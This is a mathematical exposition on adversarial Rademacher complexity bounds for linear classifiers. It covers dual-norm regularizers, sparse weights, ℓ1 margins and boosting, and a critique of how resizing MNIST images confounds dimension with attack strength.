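The attack raises the complexity only through sign patterns for which v is larger than ‖u‖_2. In the two-example sample with ε = 0.5, no sign pattern meets this condition, so the adversarial complexity is 0.81W, the same as the standard complexity. In the dense data with 784 features, ‖u‖_2 stays close to √1000, or about 32, while v has a standard deviation of about 3.2. To reach ‖u‖_2, v would have to deviate by ten standard deviations, so the attack adds almost nothing, much less than the 0.0016 that the upper bound allows. The attack's term reaches its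 full size when all inputs are zero, because then u = 0.

The same formula holds for any attack norm if the constraint uses the dual norm, with ‖u‖_2 replaced by the attack norm of u.

### Regularizers that are not ℓp norms

Awasthi and colleagues end by suggesting regularizing by the dual norm of any attack norm, and leave this for future work. A regularizer is a function Ω(w) that training keeps small, such as ‖w‖_2². The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖_*, is the largest value of ⟨w,δ⟩ over perturbations δ of size at most 1 in the attack norm. An attack of size ε therefore lowers a score by at most ε‖w‖_*.

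Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, bound the complexity for the class of weights with Ω(w) ≤ W². They need Ω to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction. Precisely, a continuous Ω is κ-strongly convex in some norm if, for any two weight vectors w and w′, its value at the midpoint is at least κ‖w − w′‖²/8 below the average of its values at w and w′. For ‖w‖_2², the difference is exactly ‖w − w′‖_2²/4, so κ = 2. If B is the largest size of an example in the dual of the norm used for strong convexity, their bound is

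R_adv ≤ WB · √(2/(κn)) + (ε/(2√n)) · sup ‖w‖_*,

where the supremum runs over all w with Ω(w) ≤ W².

The first term comes from a theorem of Kakade and colleagues on the standard complexity. For 1 < p ≤ 2, the regularizer ‖w‖_p² has κ = 2(p − 1), and the term becomes the bound WB√((q−1)/n) from the introduction. The squared ℓ1 norm equals 1 everywhere on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so it has no curvature there and cannot serve as the regularizer. The standard complexity for p = 1 therefore requires the separate bound with √(2 log(2d)).

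The second term follows from splitting the supremum, as for ℓp norms, and does not require strong convexity. Vilucchio and colleagues prove only upper bounds, but the sign-flipping argument also works here if Ω(w) = Ω(−w) and the class contains w = 0. It shows that R_adv is at least R_S and at least 1/√2 times the second term.

### A two-feature example

ℓp attacks treat all features alike. To describe an attacker who can change some features more easily than others, Vilucchio and colleagues use a Mahalanobis norm, which gives each direction its own weight. In the simplest case the attack must satisfy

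λ_1δ_1² + … + λ_dδ_d² ≤ ε²,

so the attacker can move feature j by at most ε/√λ_j. A large λ_j means a feature that is hard to change. The dual norm has the reciprocals, and the attack lowers the score by up to ε√(w_1²/λ_1 + … + w_d²/λ_d).

Let the regularizer be α_1w_1² + … + α_dw_d², again limited to W². Each unit of the regularizer spent on feature j adds 1/(λ_jα_j) to the sum under the square root. The worst classifier spends everything on the feature where this ratio is largest, so the attack's term is at most

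(εW/(2√n)) · √(max_j 1/(λ_jα_j)).

The same formula holds for general positive definite matrices if the attack and the regularizer have the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues λ_j and α_j respectively. With ordinary ℓ2 weights, every α_j is 1 and only the smallest λ_j matters. The number of features does not appear unless the λ_j depend on it.

In an example with two features, λ_1 = 1 and λ_2 = 2.5, so the attacker can move the first feature by ε and the second by only 0.63ε. The table compares three regularizers, scaled so that α_1 + α_2 = 2. The attack factor is √(max_j 1/(λ_jα_j)). The data factor is the dual norm of the input (1, 1). If no example has a larger dual norm, the standard complexity is at most W/√n times this factor.

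| α_1, α_2 | Attack factor | Data factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57, 1.43 (proportional to λ) | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| 1, 1 (ordinary ℓ2) | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1.43, 0.57 (proportional to 1/λ) | 0.84 | 1.57 |

For α_1 + α_2 = 2, the attack factor is smallest when α is proportional to 1/λ, which makes the ratio 1/(λ_jα_j) the same for both features. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore recommend using the inverse of the attack's matrix as the regularizer.

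Their recommendation is based only on the attack's term, but the change also affects the data factor, so whether it improves the bound depends on the data. For the input (1, 1), the data factor rises by 11% while the attack factor falls by 16%. Because the attack factor is multiplied by ε/2, the total bound improves on ordinary ℓ2 only if ε is above about 1.85, when the attacker can move each feature by more than its value. If the examples lie mostly along the first feature, as with (1, 0), the inverse regularizer lowers both factors and is better for every ε. In simulations with 1,000 Gaussian features of equal variance, half with each of these two values of λ, Vilucchio and colleagues still found that the inverse regularizer gave the lowest error under attack of the three, and its advantage grew with ε.

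### When each input has its own permitted perturbations

So far the attacker has had the same set of perturbations available at every input, which describes attacks on text poorly because some sentences are easier to rephrase than others. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) studies classifiers that turn a text into a vector x and then apply a linear classifier to x. The attacker may paraphrase the text as long as a second model maps the paraphrase to a vector close to the original's.

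For small changes, the paraphrases of a text move x within an ellipsoid. A positive semidefinite matrix S(x) describes its shape, and the robust score is approximately

y⟨w,x⟩ − ε√(wᵀS(x)w).

The attacker can move x by up to ε√s along an eigenvector of S(x) with eigenvalue s. Larger eigenvalues therefore let the attacker move x farther, whereas larger values of λ_j restrict the attacker more.

The penalty now varies from example to example, so the earlier proof no longer works. When all examples share one penalty, it is multiplied by the sum of the random signs, Σσ_i, in which the plus and minus signs largely cancel. With separate penalties, some w can make the penalty large on examples with sign −1 and small on examples with sign +1, so the penalties alone can fit the random signs.

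Restricting the attacker can increase the adversarial Rademacher complexity, even though it never lowers a robust score. Suppose there are two examples with two features each, both inputs are zero, and ‖w‖_2 ≤ W. The attacker can change only the first feature of the first example and only the second feature of the second example, each by at most ε, so the penalties are ε|w_1| and ε|w_2|. If the signs are + and −, the quantity to maximize is ε|w_2| − ε|w_1|, which reaches εW when all the weight is on the second feature. If both examples had the same penalty, the two terms would cancel. Averaging over the four sign patterns gives a complexity of 0.43εW. If the attacker could instead make any change of ℓ2 norm up to ε to either example, the complexity would be only 0.25εW.

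With more features, the effect can be so large that the complexity does not shrink as n grows. Suppose there are n zero inputs and 2^n features, one for each subset of the examples, and the attacker can change a feature only in the examples of its subset. For any sign pattern, there is a feature that the attacker can change in exactly the examples with sign −1. Placing all the weight on that feature gives a complexity of εW/2, even though no eigenvalue of any S(x_i) is larger than 1. A shared ℓ2 attack of size ε would add at most εW/(2√n). Limiting how far the attacker can move in any one direction is therefore not enough to control the complexity.

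Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same point, and use the trace of S(x) instead, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. Let τ be the average trace over the sample. For ℓ2-bounded weights without a bias term, their proof gives

R_adv ≤ R_S + CεW · √(τ/n),

where C is a universal constant. They first split off the penalties as a class of their own. Each penalty is ε times the length of the vector S(x_i)^(1/2)w, and a contraction inequality for vectors lets them replace that length by the vector's inner product with random noise. The result is linear in w, so duality applies as it did for the standard complexity. The noise has a separate component for every direction, which is why all the eigenvalues contribute to the bound and not only the largest.

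The trace in this bound can grow with d, although d does not appear explicitly. If S(x) is the identity matrix for every input, the attack is an ordinary ℓ2 attack, the trace is d, and the bound on the attack's term is CεW√(d/n). The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues gives εW/(2√n) for the same attack, so the factor √d comes only from the method of proof. The trace bound is more useful when the attacker can move inputs in only a few directions. If each text can move in at most 10 independent directions and no eigenvalue exceeds Λ, then τ is at most 10Λ, regardless of d.

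The earlier bound extends to attacks whose size, but not shape, varies between inputs. Suppose the attack on example i has size ε_i in a fixed norm. The penalties are then ε_i‖w‖_*, and their sum with random signs σ_i is ‖w‖_*Σσ_iε_i. The average absolute value of Σσ_iε_i is at most √(Σε_i²), so the bound holds with ε replaced by the root mean square of the ε_i.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also give a bound on the error rate that uses only the largest eigenvalue, but it contains d. They cover the set of allowed weights with a finite grid. If no eigenvalue exceeds Λ, replacing w by a nearby w′ changes any penalty by at most ε√Λ · ‖w − w′‖_2, so a fine enough grid represents the whole class. If every input has ℓ2 norm at most B, the complexity contributes a term of order

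√(d · log(1 + CW(B + ε√Λ)/γ)/n)

to the bound on the error rate under attack, where γ is the robust score below which a training example counts as an error. The attack size appears only inside the logarithm, so even a strong attack changes this term little. But the term is small only when n is much larger than d, with or without an attack. In the example with 2^n features it is far above 1, as it has to be. Neither of their bounds comes with a matching lower bound, so for perturbation sets that vary in shape, the correct dependence on the dimension is still open between the two.

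## Weights with bounded ℓ1 norm or few non-zero entries

For weights with ‖w‖_1 ≤ W under an ℓ∞ attack, the factor m is 1, and the general bounds of Awasthi and colleagues become

max{R_S, εW/(2√2 · √n)} ≤ R_adv ≤ R_S + εW/(2√n).

If no feature exceeds B in absolute value, R_S is still at most WB√(2 log(2d)/n). So the polynomial factor disappears and the logarithm stays.

The logarithmic term is usually much larger than the attack's term. With n = 1,000, W = B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the attack's term is at most 0.0016, while the bound on R_S is 0.12 for 784 features and 0.15 for 78,400. These are upper bounds, but a similar comparison holds for the complexity itself. Let b be the largest root mean square of any feature over the sample. The lower bound in Awasthi and colleagues' note on linear hypothesis sets gives R_S ≥ Wb/√(2n), so the attack multiplies the complexity by at most 1 + ε/(√2 · b).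 For b = 1 and ε = 0.1, the increase is at most about 7% for any number of features.

The true increase is often smaller still. The ℓ1 norm is dual to the attack norm here, so the exact formula from the previous section applies:

R_adv = R_S + (W/n) · E(v − ‖u‖_∞)_+.

The attack adds to the complexity only through sign patterns in which v exceeds every |u_j|. In the two-example sample with ε = 0.5 this never happens, and both complexities are 0.75W. With 784 independent features of size B and random sign, the largest |u_j| is typically above 3B√n, while v has a standard deviation of ε√n, so even an attack with ε = B adds almost nothing.

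The importance of the logarithm depends on how many features are of comparable size. *Structured Sparsity and Generalization* (2011) gives a bound that holds even for infinitely many features if the data satisfy a moment condition. Roughly, the bound replaces d inside the logarithm with the sum of the features' mean squares divided by the largest mean square. If feature j always has size 1/j, this ratio stays below 1.65 for every d. If all features have size 1, the ratio equals d, so the logarithmic dependence on d remains.

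### A rule for any symmetric set of weights

The sign-flipping proof works for any set of weight vectors that contains −w whenever it contains w, not just for ℓp balls. Let M be the supremum of the ℓ1 norms of the vectors in the set, and M₀ the infimum.

For the upper bound, we split the supremum in (A) as before, which leaves the largest value of −v‖w‖_1. This is −vM₀ when v is positive and |v|M when v is negative. Both signs are equally likely, so the attack adds at most

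T = ε(M − M₀) · E|Σσ_i|/(2n) ≤ ε(M − M₀)/(2√n).

For the lower bound, averaging (B) and (C) gives T again, so max{R_S, T} ≤ R_adv ≤ R_S + T for every such set. If the set contains w = 0, then M₀ = 0 and T depends on the set only through its largest ℓ1 norm.

For ℓp-bounded weights, M is Wd^(1/q), and the rule reduces to the theorem of Yin and colleagues. In general, the attack's term depends on the dimension d only through the range of ℓ1 norms, so it grows with d exactly when that range does.

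### When every weight vector has the same ℓ1 norm

If M = M₀, then T = 0 and the attack adds nothing to the complexity, because every robust score is the ordinary score minus the same constant εM. Subtracting a constant from every function in a class does not change how well the class fits random signs on average.

Classifiers can be vulnerable to an attack that leaves the Rademacher complexity of their class unchanged. An example is the class of 2^d weight vectors whose coordinates are all 1/√d or −1/√d. Each has ℓ2 norm 1 and ℓ1 norm √d, so an attacker can lower every score by ε√d, the largest reduction possible for weights of ℓ2 norm 1. The complexity does not change because the reduction is the same for every vector in the class.

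Rademacher complexity bounds only the gap between training and test error, and an attack can raise both errors without widening that gap. Suppose that no feature exceeds B in absolute value and that ε is larger than B. Every score is at most B‖w‖_1, and the attack lowers it by ε‖w‖_1, so every robust score of every non-zero w is negative. The error under attack is then 100% on both training data and new data, and the robust generalization gap is zero.

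Fixing the ℓ1 norm does not even exclude any classifier except w = 0, because we can rescale any other w to ‖w‖_1 = 1 without changing its predictions, with or without an attack. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the rescaled classifiers satisfy

error under attack ≤ F + (2/γ) · R_S + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where F is the fraction of training examples with a score of at most ε + γ. The attack size now appears only in F. The dimension has not vanished, though, because rescaling also shrinks the scores. The vector of 10,000 equal weights with ℓ2 norm 1 has ℓ1 norm 100, so its scores become 100 times smaller. To keep the same training loss without an attack, γ has to shrink by the same factor.

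### Few non-zero weights

Now let the class consist of all k-sparse weights with ‖w‖_2 ≤ W. A vector with k non-zero coordinates has ‖w‖_1 ≤ √k‖w‖_2, and k equal weights attain this. The class is symmetric and contains 0, so the rule applies with M = W√k:

εW√k/(2√2 · √n) ≤ T ≤ εW√k/(2√n).

In both bounds, √k replaces the factor √d that appears for ℓ2-bounded weights. The learner does not need to know in advance which k features matter, because the class includes every choice of k features.

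The standard complexity also has a simple form. For a given vector Σσ_ix_i, the best k-sparse w puts all its weight on the k coordinates that are largest in absolute value. R_S is therefore W/n times the average ℓ2 norm of those k coordinates. This "k largest entries" norm is the dual of the k-support norm, which Argyriou, Foygel and Srebro (2012), in *Sparse Prediction with the k-Support Norm*, introduced for learning sparse predictors. It is at most √k times the largest coordinate, so

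R_S ≤ WB√(2k log(2d)/n).

For larger k, one can replace 2 log(2d) by (8/3) log(2d/k). By convexity, the exponential of the average of the k largest squares u_j² is at most the average of their exponentials, which is at most 1/k times the sum of the exponentials over all d features. Since E exp(3u_j²/(8nB²)) ≤ 2, taking logarithms gives the bound.

The class also lies inside the ℓ2 ball, so R_S is at most W/√n times the largest ‖x_i‖_2. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof of this standard bound.

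Suppose there are n = 10,000 examples, each with d = 10,000 features equal to +1 or −1, and that W = 1, ε = 0.1 and k = 25.

| Weights | Largest ℓ1 norm | Standard complexity | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1 | 100 | at most 1 | 0.040 |
| ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1 and 25-sparse | 5 | at most 0.21 | 0.0020 |
| ‖w‖_1 ≤ 5 | 5 | at most 0.22 | 0.0020 |

Sparsity reduces the attack's term by a factor of √(10,000/25) = 20. The standard complexity falls by more in absolute terms, because the features here are ten times the size of the attack.

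Suppose the label agrees with at least 19 of the same 25 features on every training example. If each of these features has weight 0.2, the scores are at least (19 − 6)/5 = 2.6. The attack lowers the scores by 0.5, so the robust scores are at least 2.1, and a ramp of width γ = 2 gives zero training loss. With δ = 0.05, the error under attack on new data is at most about 25%. The bounds in the first row of the table give no guarantee for this classifier because their sum exceeds 1.

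Finding the best k-sparse predictor is NP-hard, as Argyriou and colleagues note, so in practice one trains over a larger convex set. Three common choices all have the same largest ℓ1 norm, W√k, and hence the same T:

- The ℓ1 ball ‖w‖_1 ≤ W√k is the simplest.
- The elastic net keeps the constraint ‖w‖_2 ≤ W as well. Its standard complexity is at most √2 times that of the sparse class.
- The k-support ball is the convex hull of the sparse class. It has exactly the same R_S as the sparse class, because a linear function is never larger on a convex hull than on the original set.

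The size of the non-zero weights matters as much as their number. If we bound each weight by |w_j| ≤ 1 instead of bounding ‖w‖_2, the largest ℓ1 norm is k rather than √k, and n has to grow like k² to keep T constant. Argyriou and colleagues describe a similar increase in the non-adversarial setting. With bounded features, replacing the sparsity constraint with ‖w‖_1 ≤ k requires on the order of k² log d examples, while replacing it with ‖w‖_1 ≤ W√k requires only on the order of k log d for fixed W.

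### The ℓ∞ margin

The ratio of a score to the ℓ1 norm has a geometric meaning. The decision boundary of a linear classifier is the set of points z with ⟨w,z⟩ = 0. Since an ℓ∞ attack of size t can change ⟨w,x⟩ by up to t‖w‖_1, the ℓ∞ distance from x to the boundary is

|⟨w,x⟩|/‖w‖_1.

For w = (3, −4) and x = (2, 1) this is 2/7, or about 0.29, so the attack of size 0.1 in the introduction failed and the attack of size 0.3 succeeded. In ℓ2 norm the distance is 2/5. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) gives a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm, with the dual norm of the weights in place of ‖w‖_1.

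The ℓ1 margin of w is the smallest value of y⟨w,x⟩/‖w‖_1 over the training examples. When it is positive, it is the size that an ℓ∞ attack must reach to change the prediction on some training example. For weights with ‖w‖_1 = 1, the robust margin is the ℓ1 margin minus ε, so the same w maximizes both for every ε. Under ‖w‖_2 = 1, the penalty ε‖w‖_1 differs between classifiers, so the w with the largest robust margin can change with ε.

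If some linear classifier separates the training data, maximizing the ℓ1 margin is a linear program. For data that no linear classifier separates, Mangasarian minimizes the total distance of the misclassified points from the plane, and finds a polynomial-time method when distance is measured in the ℓ1 norm but not in the ℓ∞ norm.

### Boosting

Boosting methods relied on the ℓ1 margin long before adversarial attacks became a topic. A boosted classifier is a weighted vote among simple base classifiers that each output +1 or −1. AdaBoost, the best-known method, adds base classifiers one at a time to correct the mistakes of the current vote. If we treat the outputs of the d base classifiers as features, the vote is a linear classifier. Its weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so their ℓ1 norm is always 1. The margin of an example is the total weight of the base classifiers that label it correctly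 minus the total weight of those that label it incorrectly.

Schapire and colleagues proved the first margin bound for such votes in 1998. As Larsen and Schalburg (2025) state it in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, with probability at least 1 − δ every vote satisfies

error rate ≤ F_θ + c√(log n · log d/(θ²n) + log(e/δ)/n),

where F_θ is the fraction of training examples with margin at most θ, and c is a universal constant. The number of base classifiers enters only through its logarithm, as it does in the bound for p = 1.

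Larsen and Schalburg tighten this bound to match a known lower bound up to constants, except possibly for extremely large n. Their main change is to replace log n with log(e/F_θ) in the leading term. The factor log d remains, and the lower bound also contains it: for suitable data and base classifiers, some vote has an error rate that exceeds F_θ by a constant times √(F_θ log(e/F_θ) log d/(θ²n)). These results concern error rates directly, so the log d factor is not an artefact of measuring complexity before applying a bounded loss.

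Boosting also tends to find classifiers with a large ℓ1 margin. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, show that boosting approximately minimizes its loss under an ℓ1 constraint that loosens with each iteration. On separable data, the solution converges to the separating plane with the largest ℓ1 margin. *AdaBoost and robust one-bit compressed sensing* (2021) describes the same limit for AdaBoost with an infinitesimally small learning rate. Boosting therefore approaches the linear classifier that tolerates the largest ℓ∞ attack on its training features, even though it trains without adversarial examples.

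However, those features are the base classifiers' votes, not the raw inputs. A small change to an image may flip a base classifier from +1 to −1, which changes that feature by 2. With an ℓ1 margin of 0.3, the prediction stays the same as long as the flipped votes have less than 0.15 of the total weight, but the margin does not limit how many votes a small change to the image can flip.

*A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting and Minimum-ℓ1-Norm Interpolated Classifiers* (2020) studies variants of AdaBoost that converge to the largest ℓp margin for any p ≥ 1. Dividing a score by ‖w‖_p gives the distance to the boundary in the dual ℓq norm, so each variant favours robustness to ℓq attacks.

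### Whether a good classifier fits inside the constraint

An experiment by Yin and colleagues supports the use of the ℓ1 norm. They trained linear classifiers on attacked examples from MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and added λ times the ℓ1 norm of the weights to the training loss. They ran each setting ten times, using 1,000 random training images per run. The robust generalization gap shrank as λ increased. But a smaller gap does not imply a smaller test error. A large enough λ forces all the weights to zero, which makes the gap zero only because the classifier's output no longer depends on the image.

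The bound for p = 1 likewise helps only if a good classifier satisfies ‖w‖_1 ≤ W. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) repeats the advice of Awasthi and colleagues to choose the weight norm so that the dimension-dependent term disappears. This choice removes d from the formula for a fixed W, but W may have to grow with d, depending on whether the good classifiers are sparse or dense.

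Suppose the only good classifier has equal weights on all d features and ℓ2 norm 1. Its ℓ1 norm is √d, so we need W = √d, and the attack's term is at most ε√d/(2√n), the same as for p = 2. With features of size B, the bound on the standard part is B√(d/n) for the ℓ2 ball and larger by a factor of √(2 log(2d)) for the ℓ1 ball.

A large W loosens the bound mainly through its standard part. Suppose a classifier with ‖w‖_1 = W has robust scores of at least γ on the training data, and the attack removes half of its smallest clean score, so that εW = γ. The attack's term then adds at most (2/γ) · εW/(2√n) = 1/√n to the bound on the error rate, in any dimension. The standard part adds up to (2B/ε)√(2 log(2d)/n). With B = 1, ε = 0.1 and 10,000 features, the standard part falls to 0.1 at about 790,000 examples, where the attack's term adds about 0.001.

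## Resized MNIST images and the scale of the data

Yin and colleagues also used MNIST to test whether the robust generalization gap grows with the number of features. As in their experiment with the ℓ1 penalty, they trained a ten-class linear classifier on only 1,000 random training images to make the gap easy to see. They alternated between attacking a small batch of images and taking a gradient step to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a smooth loss that falls as the correct class's score rises relative to the others.

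This time Yin and colleagues set the ℓ1 penalty to zero and made two further versions of each 28 × 28 image. For the 56 × 56 version, with 3,136 features, they replaced each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. For the 14 × 14 version, with 196 features, they replaced each 2 × 2 patch with a single pixel whose value is the square root of the sum of the four squared values. Both rules preserve the ℓ2 norm of every image, and therefore the standard bound for p = 2, while √d goes from 14 to 28 to 56. The gap grew with d, and they conclude that robust generalization is harder in higher-dimensional feature spaces, as their theorem suggests.

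### Four copies of each pixel

The enlarged images contain no new information, so it is worth working out why the gap changes at all. Take any classifier w for the 28 × 28 images and give each of the four copies of pixel j the weight w_j/2. Together the copies contribute

4 · (w_j/2) · (x_j/2) = w_jx_j,

so every image keeps its score. The ℓ2 norm of the weights does not change either, but the ℓ1 norm doubles, because four weights of size |w_j|/2 add up to 2|w_j|. An attack of size ε therefore lowers the score by 2ε‖w‖_1. An attack of size 2ε on the original images does exactly the same damage.

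No other choice of weights avoids this. If the four copies have weights v_1, …, v_4, their contribution to the score depends only on the sum of the weights, so replacing each weight by the average of the four does not change the score. It also cannot increase the penalty, because |v_1 + … + v_4| is at most |v_1| + … + |v_4|. For example, the weights (4, 4, −1, −1) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) both contribute 3x_j, but the penalty is 10ε for the first set and 6ε for the second. At least one best robust classifier for the enlarged images therefore has equal weights on the four copies of each pixel, and it corresponds to a best robust classifier for the original images under an attack of size 2ε.

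The same holds for ten classes and for any loss function. Moving all four copies of a pixel together by up to ε has the same effect on the class scores as moving the original pixel by up to 2ε. The attacker gains no advantage from moving the copies separately if their weights are equal. If the weights differ, moving the copies together already does as much damage as an attack of size 2ε does to the averaged classifier.

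If the copies of each pixel start with equal weights, they receive equal updates, so gradient descent at d = 3,136 with attack ε also matches gradient descent at d = 784 with attack 2ε step by step, given the same batches and step size. From a random start, the match is no longer exact. With an ℓ1 penalty, the setting (ε, λ) on the enlarged images corresponds to (2ε, 2λ) on the originals.

So if we plot the gap against ε, the curve for 3,136 features should be the curve for 784 features compressed to half its width, apart from noise. A larger gap at 3,136 features means only that, on the original images, an attack of size 2ε produces a larger gap than an attack of size ε. If we copy each pixel and multiply the values by s, the same averaging argument shows that an attack of size ε on the result is equivalent to an attack of size ε/s on the original, regardless of the number of copies. Halving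 the brightness of a 28 × 28 image, without copying any pixels, would therefore make the robust problem harder by the same amount.

The adversarial Rademacher complexity behaves in the same way. In the exact formula for p = 2, each coordinate u_j turns into four coordinates u_j/2, and

4 · (|u_j|/2 − v)_+² = (|u_j| − 2v)_+².

Since v is proportional to ε, the complexity at d = 3,136 and attack ε equals the complexity at d = 784 and attack 2ε for every sample. The experiment therefore agrees with the theorem, but between these two sizes, increasing the dimension is equivalent to strengthening the attack relative to the data.

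If pixels in the original images range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), those in the enlarged images range from 0 to 0.5. An attacker with ε = 0.25 can then turn every enlarged image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust. Doing the same to the original images requires ε = 0.5.

The comparison between 196 and 784 features is harder to interpret. A patch of four pixels of value a becomes one pixel of value 2a, so the equivalence holds again for images made entirely of such patches. But the shrinking rule discards detail, because a patch with one white pixel gives the value 1 wherever that pixel is. The smaller classifier also has only 1,960 weights, against 7,840, so its gap may be smaller even without an attack. Some of the difference may be a real effect of dimension, but the design does not separate it from the change in brightness and the loss of detail.

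### Enlarging without dimming

Enlarging an image usually keeps white pixels white. If each pixel of value a becomes four pixels of value a, then s = 1 and an attack of size ε on the enlarged images is equivalent to an attack of size ε on the originals. The best robust classifier makes the same predictions at both sizes and has the same gap, even though d has quadrupled.

An earlier experiment used this scaling. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) trained linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s, once on 28 × 28 images and once on 200 × 200 images, which have about 51 times as many pixels. The perturbations needed to fool the classifier were no less visible at the larger size. The paper argues that the attack's effect on the score grows in proportion to d, but so does the score itself if the distributions of pixels and weights stay the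 same, so their ratio is constant. In a related argument, *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes the common intuition that many tiny changes add up to a large one in high dimension. It argues that a linear classifier is vulnerable when its boundary lies close to the data, which can happen in any number of dimensions. Both works study how easily an attacker can fool a given classifier, not the generalization gap.

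The constant ratio depends on the weights being matched to the data. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2018) considers weights at the start of training, which are random and typically of size 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attack then changes the output by an amount of order ε · d · 1/√d = ε√d. The score on a fixed image stays about the same size as d grows, because its terms have random signs and mostly cancel. So for random weights, the attack's effect relative to the score grows in proportion to √d, even if the pixels keep their values.

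Copying each pixel four times, from 784 to 3,136 pixels, doubles the typical ℓ1 norm of random weights from about 22 to about 45. Averaging the weights over each group of four copies brings the norm back to about 22 without changing any score. Ordinary training does little to favor this averaging because it depends only on the scores, whereas adversarial training penalizes the ℓ1 norm directly. This is consistent with the results of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues for trained neural networks, where the dependence on dimension persisted after ordinary training but faded, and eventually vanished, as they strengthened the adversarial regularization.

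Photographs taken at higher resolution contain new detail as well as more pixels. If each 2 × 2 patch of the sharp image averages to the corresponding pixel j of the coarse one, any coarse classifier with weights w_j can be reproduced by putting weight w_j/4 on each pixel of the patch, with the same score and robust score. The lowest achievable error under attack therefore cannot rise with resolution. The generalization gap may still grow, because the classifier has more weights to fit to the same number of examples.

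Trained classifiers can be worse than the best achievable ones. In the image experiments of *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), adversarial examples became easier to make at higher resolution. On one dataset, the average mean squared change needed fell by a factor of 15 between resolutions 64 and 400, so the change to a typical pixel fell by a factor of about four.

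Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, adapted the MNIST design of Yin and colleagues, replacing the linear classifier with a convolutional network. Chu used the same three dimensions, 1,000 training images and ten runs for each attack size, and found a larger gap at 196 features than at 3,136, the reverse of the linear result. The attacks clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. If white pixels have the value 1 at all three image sizes, an ℓ∞ attack of a given ε is equally strong at each size, and the copying argument gives no reason to expect the gap to grow with dimension. But a convolutional network differs from a linear classifier in many other ways, so this result is weak evidence about the linear case.

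### The size of the attack relative to a typical feature

For p = 2, the comparison does not depend on images or copies. If every example has ‖x_i‖_2 ≤ B, the standard complexity is at most WB/√n and the attack's term is at most εW√d/(2√n). The ratio of the two bounds is

ε√d/(2B).

Let s now be B/√d, the root mean square size of a feature in an example of norm B. The ratio is then ε/(2s). If every example has norm exactly B, the lower bounds from earlier sections show that the true ratio T/R_S is between 0.35 and 0.71 times ε/s. Whether this ratio grows with dimension therefore depends on how s changes with d.

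If the norm B stays fixed as d grows, the feature size s shrinks like 1/√d and the ratio grows like √d. If s stays fixed, B grows like √d and the ratio is constant. The table shows both cases for n = 1,000, W = 1 and ε = 0.1. Both start from examples with 784 features and norm 7, where s = 0.25.

| Features | Attack's term | Standard bound, norm fixed at 7 | Ratio | Standard bound, s fixed at 0.25 | Ratio |
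|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | 0.022 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| 784 | 0.044 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| 3,136 | 0.089 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.2 |
| 78,400 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

The attack's term is the same under both scalings, but when the features keep their size, the largest possible score WB grows too. If the actual scores also grow in proportion to √d, a ramp loss whose width γ grows at the same rate gives the same training loss, and the attack adds the same amount to the bound on the error rate at every dimension.

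In the earlier numerical example, the examples have norm 1 and ε = 0.1. With 78,400 features, s is only 0.0036, so the attack is 28 times the size of a typical feature. The previous section showed that if all features have the same size s, every classifier fails on every example once ε exceeds s. Since T/R_S is at most 0.71ε/s, the attack's term can exceed the standard complexity only when ε is above 1.4s, and at that point robust classification of such data is already impossible.

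### Adding a black border

The attack's term can dominate in a solvable problem if most features are small and a few are large. The simplest example is to add a black border 14 pixels wide to every side of each MNIST image, which also gives 3,136 features. The border doesn't change the ℓ2 norm or the brightness of the original pixels. Any weight on the border only lowers the robust scores, so the best robust classifier puts no weight there. The table compares the bordered images with the two kinds of copying, for p = 2 and a fixed W.

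| From 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 | ℓ2 norm of an image | Ratio T/R_S | Best robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of a/2 | unchanged | doubles | same as for attack 2ε |
| Four copies of a | doubles | unchanged | same as for attack ε |
| Black border | unchanged | doubles | same as for attack ε |

Adding the border increases the complexity because the class then includes classifiers that put weight on the border, which lowers each classifier's robust score by the same amount on every image. The increase does not come from a stronger attack. The border also does not make the best classifier worse, and adversarial training that starts with zero weights on the border leaves them at zero.

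### Which claims depend on the scale

The size of the attack's term needs no assumption about the data, but the claim that an attack increases the complexity by a factor that grows with d requires one. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this for the theorem, writing that the adversarial complexity could be of a larger order than the standard one, depending on the distribution of the data. They state no such condition when they summarize the experiment as showing that robust generalization is harder in higher dimension. They call the comparison fair because it fixes the ℓ2 norm. It is fair for isolating the attack's term in the p = 2 bound, but not for testing whether more pixels make a task harder, because each pixel gets dimmer while the attack stays the same size.

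The scale of the data must be stated even when the ℓ1 norm is bounded, although the formula for p = 1 contains no d. In the enlarged MNIST images, the attack is twice as strong relative to the pixels. With p = 1 and fixed W, the attack's term stays the same but the standard complexity halves, because every coordinate of u halves. The ratio of the attack's term to the standard complexity therefore doubles, as it does for p = 2. Keeping the same classifiers available would require doubling W, which restores the standard complexity and doubles the attack's term.

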